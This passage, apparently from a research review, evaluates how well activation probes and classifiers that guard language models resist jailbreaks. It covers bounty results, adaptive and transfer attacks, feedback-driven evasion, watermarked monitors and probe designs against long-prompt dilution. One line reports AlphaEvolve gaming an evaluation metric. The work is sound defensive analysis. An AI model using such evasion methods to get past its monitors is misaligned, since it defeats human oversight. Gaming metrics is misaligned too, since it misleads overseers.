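The same experiment shows why the checks on weak attacks matter. Aremu and colleagues also attacked two monitors that read text. When they switched from the non-adaptive attack to the adaptive one, the miss rate fell from 90 to 85 percent for one monitor and from 88 to 79 percent for the other. Knowing more about a monitor can't make an attacker worse off, because they can always use the simpler attack. The lower figures are therefore better evidence of a poor adaptive attack than of strong monitors, and 90 and 88 percent are the safer estimates. The results for the monitor with the secret key may also reflect a weak attack.

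In June 2026, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) also reported tests of probes on Llama and Mistral models against fixed and adaptive attacks, but these results no longer count as evidence. In November, Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code mean the measurements "are not supported". A theoretical result in the paper is unaffected. If a defence acts only when the activations at a single layer look different from harmless ones, it can't stop a harmful input whose activations at that layer fall within the harmless range. This follows almost directly from how these defences work, and it doesn't show how easily anyone can write such an input.

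*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) reports more encouraging figures for a probe on models that generate pictures from text. These models start with random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps. Every four or five steps, the probe reads the model's current estimate of the finished picture, in the model's compressed format, and scores it for sexual, violent or other unsafe content. A second component uses the score to steer the remaining steps towards a safe picture.

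| What the attack takes into account | AUROC | Unsafe content missed by the probe | Unsafe final pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.96 | 4% | Not given |
| Only the picture | 0.91 | 9% | 28% |
| The picture and the probe | 0.87 | 13% | 31% |
| The picture, the probe and the steering | 0.83 | 17% | 35% |

Han and Lee conclude that the probe "stays robust". It kept most of its accuracy, but its miss rate was about four times as high under the strongest attack as under no attack. The attack in the second row ignores the probe, so it is the better baseline for measuring the effect of adapting. From that baseline, the miss rate roughly doubled, from 9 to 17 percent. The attacks also became more effective as they took more of the defence into account, as expected if they were built properly.

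The two studies assume very different attackers. Han and Lee's attacker changes the model's activations directly as it runs, which someone who can only type prompts can't do. These changes are limited in size, and if the limit is smaller than the distance to the probe's threshold, no attack can cross the threshold. Aremu and colleagues' attacker can only write text, but can write anything that still gets a harmful answer. This attacker is much closer to the outsider that developers of misuse monitors worry about.

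What the probes read may also matter. The image probe scores an estimate of the picture itself, and the attacker needs the picture to look unsafe, so lowering the score works against the attacker's goal. A probe on a language model may partly read the usual wording of harmful requests, which the attacker can easily change. The image probe also takes a new reading every few steps, so an attack has to mislead it repeatedly.

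Different thresholds probably explain part of the gap. Aremu and colleagues allowed very few false alarms, which raises the miss rate. Their ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on the non-adaptive attack, where it missed 75 percent of harmful answers. Han and Lee's probe had a lower AUROC, 0.83, under their strongest attack. With a threshold that kept false alarms to 1 percent, it might well miss far more than 17 percent.

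## How have monitors on deployed models fared under attack?

Anthropic and Google have both tested probes built for models that the public uses, with very different results. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a cascade whose first stage was a probe, and they found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Google's probe missed 42 percent of the harmful requests in one of its test sets. Much of the gap is probably because the two companies counted different things.

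### How Anthropic's bounty works

Anthropic does much of its red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system) through a bounty programme. The programme gives outsiders access to a guarded model and pays them for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to answer questions its safeguards should block.

Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked for a single strategy that would work on all of them. The reward depended on how many questions the strategy got answered, and the maximum ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across campaigns.

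The researchers graded participants' answers against those of a model without safeguards. A language model turned the unguarded model's answer to each question into a rubric listing the key pieces of information, then checked how many of these the participant's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers passed on more than five of the eight questions.

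This grading counts only useful answers, but it also excludes many partial successes. A jailbreak that gets full answers to five of the eight questions doesn't count as a high-risk vulnerability, and neither does one that gets 45 percent of the detail on all eight. It makes sense to worry most about strategies that work on many questions, because someone building a weapon from scratch would need many answers, but someone stuck on a single step would need only one.

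### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham and colleagues ran the bounty on four systems. The oldest used separate classifiers for the question and the answer. Its successor used an exchange classifier, a language model that reads the question and answer together. The third, a two-stage cascade, added a smaller language model that screens the traffic first. The fourth, the production system, uses a linear probe for the screening.

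The table shows the results. The 95 percent intervals follow from the counts on the assumption that attempts are independent.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
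| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

Participants in the bounty spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the cascade that includes a probe. One attack succeeded, after 30 hours of development, but nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got all eight questions answered in at least half the detail. Participants had found four universal jailbreaks for the oldest system, after 27 hours on average, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

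### Is the newest system safer?

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production system is the most robust of the four. It has the lowest rate of discovered vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. If the system were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, participants would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with a 48 percent chance of finding one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would have been about 12 percent.

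The absence of universal jailbreaks in this campaign is also weak evidence. At the oldest system's rate of four in 695,000, participants would have found 1.1 on average and had a 32 percent chance of finding none.

The counts are stronger evidence about the exchange classifier, because all three newer systems judge the answer in the context of the question. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. If the true rates were equal, the newer systems would do this well or better only about 4 to 5 percent of the time. So reading the whole exchange probably helped, but the bounty results can't show whether adding the probe did.

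Anthropic added the probe mainly to save computation, and the production system uses about an eighth as much as the two-stage cascade. For that purpose, the probe only has to avoid making the system more vulnerable. The data can't establish this either, because the top of the interval is about three times the two-stage cascade's rate.

All these calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't. Participants sent about 114 attempts per hour, or one every 32 seconds. Few people can think of a new attack that fast, so most attempts were probably small variations on a few ideas, or came from scripts. FIDO's ten presentations of each fake finger have the same problem on a smaller scale. This repetition also makes the rate per thousand attempts hard to interpret, because a participant who sends ten times as many versions of a failing idea lowers the rate without making the system safer.

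The campaigns also differed in other ways. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, and raised the maximum reward while paying less for attacks that worked on few questions. It also stopped deducting credits for each attempt, which may have encouraged participants to make more attempts. Some of these changes should have helped the attackers and others lowered the rate, so their combined effect is unclear.

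The production system also refused more traffic than the two-stage cascade, 0.050 percent compared with 0.036 percent. A stricter system should stop more attacks, whatever its design. The comparison is inexact because the figures come from different periods and models.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite as a sign of progress that the quickest vulnerability took longer to find in the production system than in any other. But testers found only one vulnerability in the production system, compared with 13 in the oldest system. The fastest of 13 would probably be lower even if the two systems were equally hard to break. The average time for the two-stage cascade was 33 hours, slightly more than the 30 hours for the production system.

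### The probe by itself

An attack can get past the production system if the exchange scores too low on the probe to be sent to the second classifier, or if it is sent on but the combined score is still too low to stop it. Cunningham and colleagues don't report which happened in the one successful attack. The bounty result therefore applies to the cascade as a whole, and the probe alone could be much easier to evade.

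They did test a similar probe on its own, using about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming by people who had not contributed to the classifiers' training data. The probe read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, with a threshold that flagged 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Attacks succeeded against it about 1.4 percent of the time, slightly more often than against a classifier made from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

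An attack success rate of 1.4 percent is impressive for such a small monitor, but the test used stored attacks and so was not adaptive. The bounty was closer to an adaptive test because participants could respond to the result of each attempt.

### What the bounty missed

Bounty participants didn't find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, despite making 569,000 attempts, nearly three times as many as on the production system. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Failure to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty is therefore weak evidence that none exists, including for the production system.

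Cunningham and colleagues don't identify the experts. They thank the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system.

Government testers can have better access than ordinary users. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving them the classifiers' scores as they worked. Testers could use the scores to see whether a failed attempt had come close, which they couldn't learn from a refusal alone. Anthropic found that this helped them discover vulnerabilities faster, as one would expect of attackers who can adapt. Their success therefore overstates what an outsider without scores could do in the same time.

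A monitor can also fail without being fooled. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as well as a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger lapse, in which an internal setting switched off blocking and logging for about 50,000 contractors.

Outsiders can't easily check the bounty's results. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers the jailbreaks, the test questions and details of the classifiers. Withholding working jailbreaks for weapons questions is reasonable, but the agreement leaves Anthropic as the main source on how many jailbreaks participants found and how serious those jailbreaks were.

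### Google's test on unfamiliar requests

Kramár and colleagues at Google tested monitors on fixed sets of prompts that deliberately differed from the training data, much as LivDet's organisers tested detectors on fakes made from new materials. They didn't measure how often attackers succeeded. All the prompts were about computer security or came from ordinary traffic. Misuse is difficult to detect in security prompts because an attacker and an engineer fixing a flaw may ask nearly the same question.

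The training set had just 3,175 examples, compared with more than a million for Reflection AI's probe. Nearly all were short prompts, and only 41 were harmful conversations with several messages. The tests included three kinds of attack missing from the training data: harmful requests inside very long prompts, requests altered with published jailbreaks, and requests that a language model had rewritten to disguise their purpose.

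The harmless prompts differed as well. Those for training came from one Google product, and those for setting the threshold and for the final test came from another. The researchers set the threshold on non-programming requests, then tested the probes on programming requests. This resembles real use, where a developer has to set the threshold before knowing what users will send.

Kramár and colleagues compared the probes with three Gemini models instructed to judge whether a prompt was harmful. The table shows some of the results. "Test error" is a weighted average over all the test sets, and "disguised requests" are those that a language model rewrote.

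| Classifier | Test error | Disguised requests missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 20.65% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 33.87% | 0.2% |
| Attention probe, alternative version | 2.50% | 22.97% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, selected version | 2.64% | 42.46% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 41.76% | 0.7% |
| Averaged linear probe | 6.18% | 47.56% | 1.05% |

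The selected probe's test error was nearly as low as that of the two larger language models and lower than that of the smallest one, at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost. But test error gives little weight to missed attacks, so a probe can have a test error below 3 percent and still miss more than two in five of the disguised requests.

The selected probe missed 183 of these 431 requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 89. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. But Gemini 2.5 Pro missed a third of the requests and Flash Lite missed about as many as the probe, so the gap doesn't show that language models are generally better at detecting disguised requests.

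The two versions of the attention probe differ only in how they combine the scores of individual tokens, yet one missed nearly twice as many disguised requests as the other. The researchers preferred the one that missed more because its overall results varied less between training runs. Another probe missed only 3.94 percent of disguised requests, but it flagged 44 percent of very long harmless prompts, so it would be useless in practice.

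How many attacks a monitor misses also depends on its threshold. In an earlier version of the analysis, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic fifty times as heavily as missed attacks, instead of ten times. The selected design then flagged 0.21 percent of ordinary short prompts but missed 69.61 percent of the disguised requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has no adjustable threshold, missed 20.65 percent under both weightings.

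### Was the "adaptive" test adaptive?

Kramár and colleagues call the set of disguised requests "adaptive red teaming". In an early version, the attacking model learned from its failures because the researchers told it which attempts had both got past a monitor and produced a harmful answer. In the final version, the model rewrote each request once, without feedback. The researchers had first tuned its instructions automatically, which raised the share of successful attempts from 20 to 26 percent.

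Success during this tuning included getting past a monitor, which Kramár and colleagues don't name. The set is adaptive under the definition by Aremu and colleagues if that monitor was a probe trained in a similar way to the selected one, but it isn't adaptive to the probe at all if the monitor was a language model reading the text. Either way, nobody changed an individual request in response to the selected probe's score. The 42.46 percent miss rate is therefore best read as a result for disguised requests in general, and an attacker who could try inputs on the probe should do at least as well.

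The researchers dropped the feedback because, over ten rounds, the attacker succeeded less often with feedback than it would have by repeating its first attempt ten times. Judged by Carlini and colleagues' checks, this suggests that the attacking model used the feedback poorly, and a better attacker might have gained a lot from it.

Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite work arguing that such a reduction may be impossible. Deploying probes in Gemini nevertheless seems reasonable, since a monitor that a determined expert can evade may still stop many less determined people.

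### Why the two companies' figures differ

Anthropic's rate of one in 198,000 and Google's rate of 42 percent aren't comparable. Anthropic divided the number of strategies that worked on at least six questions by the number of all attempts its active participants made, including experiments and attempts the model itself refused. Google measured the share of individual harmful requests that the probe missed. A monitor could miss 42 percent of one kind of disguised request and still have a tiny rate by Anthropic's method if few participants thought of that disguise or if it rarely worked on at least six questions.

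The monitors also differed in what they read and what they looked for. Google's figure is for a probe that reads only the prompt, while Anthropic's is for a cascade that also reads the answer. Questions about making a nerve agent are probably easier to tell from ordinary traffic than questions about exploiting a software flaw.

Neither figure measures the chance that a particular attacker will succeed. An estimate from Anthropic's bounty would depend on how many people tried seriously and how long each kept going. A real attacker who sent thousands of suspicious requests would risk losing their account, while bounty participants had permission to continue.

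### Machines against the bounty hunters

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bounty combined. The company expected that it might one day face more capable attackers than these, including teams backed by governments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated red-teaming system.

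Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its automated system on eight challenges from bounties held between 20 April and 11 September, testing each against three generations of biological weapons classifiers. The system did better than the best human submissions in 23 of the 24 combinations and equally well in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

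The 24 cases overlap, because an attack that works on one generation of classifier may well work on the next. But even if they amount to only a few independent tests, the system matched or beat the best human result in every case.

Anthropic published more results in November and named the system Anvil. It is built on Claude, and *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes it as designing better safeguards as well as searching for jailbreaks. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that participants in one of the human bounties on a biological weapons classifier spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

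On that evidence alone, the classifier would have looked strong. Anvil's results suggest that such a bounty partly measures the participants' limits. The same probably applies to the 1,736 hours that participants spent on the cascade with a probe, since that was also human work.

智东西 reports that Anvil also got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model in a computer security test, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. In a test on leaks of a model's reasoning, it found the first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200.

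These results are for Anthropic's safeguards as a whole, so they don't give a miss rate for an activation monitor. Radar Digital describes the biological weapons classifiers only as three generations used in production, and at least one of them may have included a probe. Anvil also had two advantages over an outsider. Its developer wouldn't close its account for suspicious requests, and an outsider would need an AI model able and willing to do this work. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so the second advantage may not last long.

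## Does it help to keep the monitor secret?

Anthropic's automated attacker could keep trying without risking the closure of its account. A real outsider has to be more careful and usually knows less about the monitor. Some developers keep details of their monitors secret to preserve this advantage, but cryptographers have warned against relying on this kind of secrecy since the nineteenth century.

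### Two views of secrecy

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to get out, because staff leave, documents leak, and anyone who has a machine can take it apart. Changing the key takes minutes, far less than the years a new design may take. By the same principle, the developer of an activation monitor should assume that attackers know how it was built. The protection then has to come from a part that attackers can't work out and the developer can replace. An ordinary probe has no such part, because retraining it produces much the same direction.

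The case for secrecy is more practical. An attacker who can neither see nor query the monitor can't tell a good attempt from a bad one, and each failed attempt gives the developer a chance to notice the attack. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against misuse for weapons, omits details that could help attackers. The company gives a similar reason for leaving details out of its public safety roadmap.

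Secrecy doesn't have to last forever to be useful. If attackers need a time F to find a working attack, the developer needs a time R to discover and repair it, and the attackers then start again, the system is open for this share of the time:

R / (F + R)

If it takes 30 days to find an attack and 5 to fix the flaw, an attack works 5 days out of every 35, or 14 percent of the time. Anthropic made a similar estimate in 2025, expecting an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days.

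Repairing a monitor can be quick. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming into an older and a newer half, then trained a classifier on variations of the older half. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11 to 0.53 percent. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation took an hour or two, though deployment could add days. However, the false positive rate on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Both halves also came from the same red-teaming exercise, so the newer attacks may have resembled the older ones more than attacks from a new source would.

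The weak point in this argument is F, the time outsiders need to find an attack. If they could match Anthropic's automated system and find one in two days, and repairs still took five, the monitor would be vulnerable 71 percent of the time.

### What an outsider can find out

Published papers already give a good deal away. Cunningham and colleagues even state the weights with which Anthropic's cascade combined its two scores.

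Attackers can learn more from refusals. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a user whose request triggers a safeguard on a Fable model usually gets an answer from a less capable model, with a notice and a label. The user can then edit the message and try again. Anthropic tells software developers that a program using the model directly receives a "refusal" code. These signals help honest customers, but they also let an attacker see the result of every attempt. The result is a little ambiguous, because the checks also cover files, web pages and anything else the model reads.

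With a cascade, an attacker can't always tell whether the probe flagged an exchange. A normal answer could mean either that the probe missed it or that the second classifier cleared it. Only a refusal shows that the probe flagged it.

If the service runs an open-weight model, an outsider can compute its activations for any text. These will match the ones the provider's monitor reads, or be close to them if the provider has compressed or further trained the model.

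### Practising on a substitute

An attacker who can't reach the real monitor may train a substitute and look for inputs that get past it. If those inputs also get past the real monitor, the attack transfers. The search happens on the attacker's own computer, so the provider can't notice or limit it.

For linear probes, the geometry shows when to expect transfer. Suppose an attack shifts the activations directly against the substitute's direction, and θ is the angle between that direction and the real probe's. Only the part of the shift that lies along the real direction counts, so the length needed to cross the real threshold is

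(s − t) / (‖w‖ cos θ)

In the earlier example, the distance to the threshold was 4. If the two probes have a cosine of 0.8, a shift of 5 is enough. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/64, so the shift would have to be about 256. Half the time, their cosine is negative, so the shift raises the real score.

Two probes trained to detect the same kind of harm in the same model probably resemble the first case. This would explain why practice on a separately trained probe helped the attacker in the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. The developer would have to choose the direction at random to make the second case more likely.

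### A monitor with a secret key

Aremu and colleagues built such a monitor in 2026 and called the method activation watermarking. A watermark is a hidden signal that someone with the right key can detect. Here the key is the starting value for a random number generator that produces a direction in the model's activation space. The method picks this direction first and then trains the model to use it to represent harm, whereas an ordinary probe looks for a direction the model already uses.

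The training data consist of harmful and harmless answers. For each token, training tries to make the following quantity small:

- harmful answer: D − λ r c
- harmless answer: D + λ r c

Here c is the cosine between the token's activation and the secret direction. Training pulls activations towards the direction when the model writes something harmful and away from it otherwise. D measures how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from the original model's, so it discourages changes in what the model writes. The weight r rises from 0 to 1 over the answer, starting at the first harmful token if there is one, because harmful answers tend to become more explicit as they go on. The constant λ sets the watermark's strength.

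In operation, the monitor averages the cosines over the answer, giving later tokens more weight, and flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold. This takes almost no extra computation. The monitor reads only the answer, which the attacker controls less directly than the prompt.

Aremu and colleagues assume that the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the method, the original model and how the provider draws keys. The attacker can train watermarked copies with other keys and send any number of requests to the real service, but doesn't know the real key, can't query the real monitor and never learns which answers it flagged. The attacker can also use the retrained model only through the service, so the provider has to keep that model's parameters secret along with the key.

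### How much the key helped

The table compares the watermark with the ordinary probe and the two text monitors from the same experiment, LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard. It shows the share of harmful answers each one missed under the automated attack, first without practice on a substitute monitor and then with it.

| Monitor | Reads | Missed, no practice | Missed, with practice | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
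| LlamaGuard | Text | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| Ordinary probe | Activations | 75% | 93% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | Activations | 68% | 37% | 68% |

The paper's main claim rests on the fourth column, where the watermark's miss rate is less than half that of the next-best monitor. But the last column is the fairer comparison, because attackers can always skip the practice. There, the watermark cut the miss rate from 88 to 68 percent, which is a real improvement but still means the monitor missed about two-thirds of harmful answers.

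On three other families of published attacks, none of which involved practice, the watermark missed between 34 and 67 percent of attacks. It missed fewer than every other monitor on two of the families, but on the third it missed 46 percent while the ordinary probe missed 33 percent.

To isolate the effect of the key, Aremu and colleagues also took attacks that had got past a monitor with one key and tried them on monitors with other keys. Between 24 and 59 percent still succeeded, 37 percent on average. So a wrong key is much less useful to an attacker than the right one, but it isn't useless. The researchers suspect that some harmful answers produce only a weak signal whatever the key. If so, changing the key won't help against those answers.

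They also looked for attacks that got past four keys at once, and found 16 among 1,000 candidates. Six of the 16 (37.5 percent) also got past a fifth key, almost exactly the rate for attacks tested against a single key. This counts somewhat against their explanation, because answers with a weak signal under four keys should tend to have a weak signal under a fifth too. But with only 16 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 18 to 61 percent.

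Attacks transferred even less well when the attacker practised on a different model. Attacks prepared on a Mistral model got harmful answers from an unmonitored Qwen model 12 to 32 percent of the time, depending on the family of attacks. With the watermark in place, between 0.2 and 13 percent got a harmful answer without being flagged. The watermark did worst against one family, where the rate fell only from 24 to 13 percent.

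The method has a replaceable key, as Kerckhoffs wanted, but replacing it means retraining the model. Retraining took about four hours on one graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters, and would take far more computing for one with hundreds of billions. The retrained model did slightly worse on most of the seven standard tests. The largest drop was 2.2 percentage points, on a programming test. A company would probably also want to repeat its other safety tests each time it changed the key.

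The largest gap in the evidence is about attackers who can query the real monitor, and Aremu and colleagues make no claim about them. If a service visibly blocked flagged answers, attackers could see which answers the monitor flagged, information they did not have in the experiments. The results therefore apply only if the monitor gives no visible sign when it flags an answer.

### What a biometric matcher gives away

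Biometrics researchers have studied this kind of leak for years. If a matcher reveals its score, an attacker can change the sample repeatedly and keep the changes that raise the score. *Reversing the Irreversible* (2024), a survey of attacks that reconstruct biometric data, reports that the BioAPI Consortium, an industry group, recommends releasing scores only in coarse steps. This hides small improvements from the attacker, but some attacks still work.

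A system can withhold the score altogether, but it still has to accept or reject the user. *Exploit the Leak* (2023) treats this yes-or-no answer as the minimum that any matcher must reveal. In *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026), Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman needed about 50 attempts to reconstruct a face template almost exactly when they could see the scores, and about 2,000 when they could see only yes or no. Encrypting the template made no difference, because the information came from the system's answers.

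Hiding the score therefore made the attack take about 40 times as many attempts, which matters most when attempts are limited. *Security Vulnerabilities Against Fingerprint Biometric System* (2018) recommends temporarily locking the system after a set number of failures. If a system allowed five attempts an hour, 50 attempts would take 10 hours and 2,000 would take almost 17 days. Rahimi and colleagues also suggest watching for suspicious sequences of attempts and adding some randomness to the answers.

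Their attacker could submit numerical descriptions of faces directly to the matcher. Someone standing in front of a camera or typing prompts can't do that, so the counts don't apply to activation monitors, though the ranking probably does. Government testers who saw the scores of Anthropic's classifiers also found weaknesses faster.

### Silent flags and account limits

Yes-or-no feedback can also be enough to get past AI safeguards. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that testers got past classifiers guarding Anthropic's and OpenAI's models knowing only whether each request had been blocked. They used 660,000 to 800,000 requests, sent from accounts exempt from bans. If an ordinary service blocked half of an attacker's requests and closed each account after 100 blocks, sending 660,000 requests would take about 3,300 accounts. UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns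 across traffic, since checks on one exchange at a time can't detect such a campaign.

Account limits are weaker than a lockout on a fingerprint reader, though. The reader can block further attempts to match one person's stored fingerprint, no matter who makes them. An AI service can only lock the account, and an attacker who opens another one faces the same monitor. Anthropic's roadmap sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for automated investigations of patterns across many users.

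Anthropic also charges for certain requests that its Fable models refuse before producing any output, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to biology, frontier language model development and attempts to copy the model's abilities, the three categories where false positives are lowest. Refused requests about computer security are free, presumably because a charge would fall on too many honest customers.

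A safeguard that doesn't show when it has been triggered would give attackers no feedback, but Anthropic's one public experiment with this lasted two days. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a safeguard that secretly weakened answers to requests for help with developing frontier language models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's original reasoning that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", whereas an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner. Fortune (2026) reports that the company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Critics objected that users could get a deliberately worse answer without knowing it, and Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

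The safeguard didn't last long enough to show whether secrecy works. The objection was fair, but it applies mainly to secretly changing the answer. A monitor can instead leave the answer unchanged and alert the company's staff. Honest users then get what they asked for, but attackers do too. Aremu and colleagues also warn that hidden monitoring without clear disclosure risks becoming opaque surveillance.

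How much this matters depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Anthropic expected in 2025 that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Silent flagging suits this kind of attack because even a poor monitor gets many chances to catch it. If a monitor misses 68 percent of harmful answers and the misses are independent, it has about a 2 percent chance of missing ten in a row. For the ordinary probe, which misses 93 percent, the chance is 48 percent. The real chances are higher because an attack that works once tends to work again. An alert sent afterwards also comes too late if a single answer is enough to do the damage.

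The company also can't close an account after one flag. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests will get about ten false flags. In the second half of 2025, banned users filed 52,000 appeals with Anthropic, which reversed 1,700 bans, about 3 percent of the cases. These figures don't measure how often bans are mistaken, because they cover bans for every reason and many people may never appeal.

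## Which designs make a monitor harder to fool?

Secrecy mostly delays attackers, so a monitor also has to resist those who know how it works. Its resistance depends on how it combines its token scores, how developers train it, which layers it reads and which other monitors they pair it with. Some of these choices add almost no overhead and make a very large difference on recorded attacks.

### Combining token scores

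A probe that averages its token scores does badly on long texts. Suppose each token in a 20-token harmful passage scores 5, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. The average is 2 in a 40-token prompt but −0.88 in a 1,000-token prompt, so a monitor with a threshold of 0 misses the passage in the longer prompt.

Kramár and colleagues tested much longer prompts, of up to about a million tokens, which they made by adding computer code to short requests. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, each of the 20 harmful tokens would need a score of about 45,000 to raise the average to 0. The averaged linear probe missed 99.13 percent of the long attacks.

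An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but it may still miss a few harmful tokens in a long input. For 20 harmful tokens to get half of the total weight in an input of 900,000 tokens, each needs roughly 45,000 times the weight of any other token. The value q · x, which determines a token's weight, must therefore be about 10.7 higher for the harmful tokens, because exp(10.7) is roughly 45,000. An attention probe that Google trained only on short prompts missed 87.88 percent of the long attacks.

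Google's MultiMax probe avoids dilution by taking the highest score instead of an average:

S = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

yⱼ is token j's activation after a small neural network has processed it. Each vₕ is a separate list of weights, called a head, and each head contributes only its highest token score. A harmful passage can therefore raise the monitor's score no matter how much harmless text surrounds it.

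The drawback is more false alarms, since a longer text has more tokens that could score high by accident. If this happens to one harmless token in a million, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens causes one 59 percent of the time. No single threshold suits both lengths, and Google had set its thresholds using short prompts.

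A rolling-window probe is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over each stretch of w neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of these averages:

Vₜ = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ)

S = maxₜ Vₜ

Both sums run over the w tokens ending at token t, and Google used w = 10. A single token with an extreme score now has less influence, unless it also gets most of the weight in its window. Text outside the window can't dilute the score of a harmful passage.

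| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 3.28% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.84% |
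| Rolling window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% |

The probes in the first two rows are trained in the same way and differ only in their combining rule. The moving average gives half of the weight to the current token, a quarter to the one before, and so on, and the monitor uses the highest average. Switching to this rule reduced the share of published jailbreaks that got past the probe from 70.48 to 2.95 percent. But the probe then flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security, so it would be useless on a service for programmers.

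The moving average did much better in an earlier study from Anthropic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested it on prompts about biological weapons. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2 percent as much compute as the guarded model, while the plain average did worse than the smallest classifier in the comparison. Harmless questions about computer security probably resemble attacks more closely than most harmless questions resemble requests for a biological weapon.

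Training on long prompts also solves the dilution problem, but it cost Google 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The rolling window worked nearly as well without that expense. It isn't a general solution, though, because the same probe missed 42 percent of disguised requests and 26 percent of attacks that built up over several messages.

Choosing a better design reduces errors more than retraining the same design many times. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. This typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points, whereas switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points. They also searched for new designs with AlphaEvolve, Google's system for automatically improving computer code, and found one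 about as good as the rolling window. However, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited flaws in the evaluation metric instead of improving the probe.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

Anthropic's probe has to score an exchange while the model is still writing, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. The paragraph is then labelled "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 percent probability of harm throughout this harmless paragraph.

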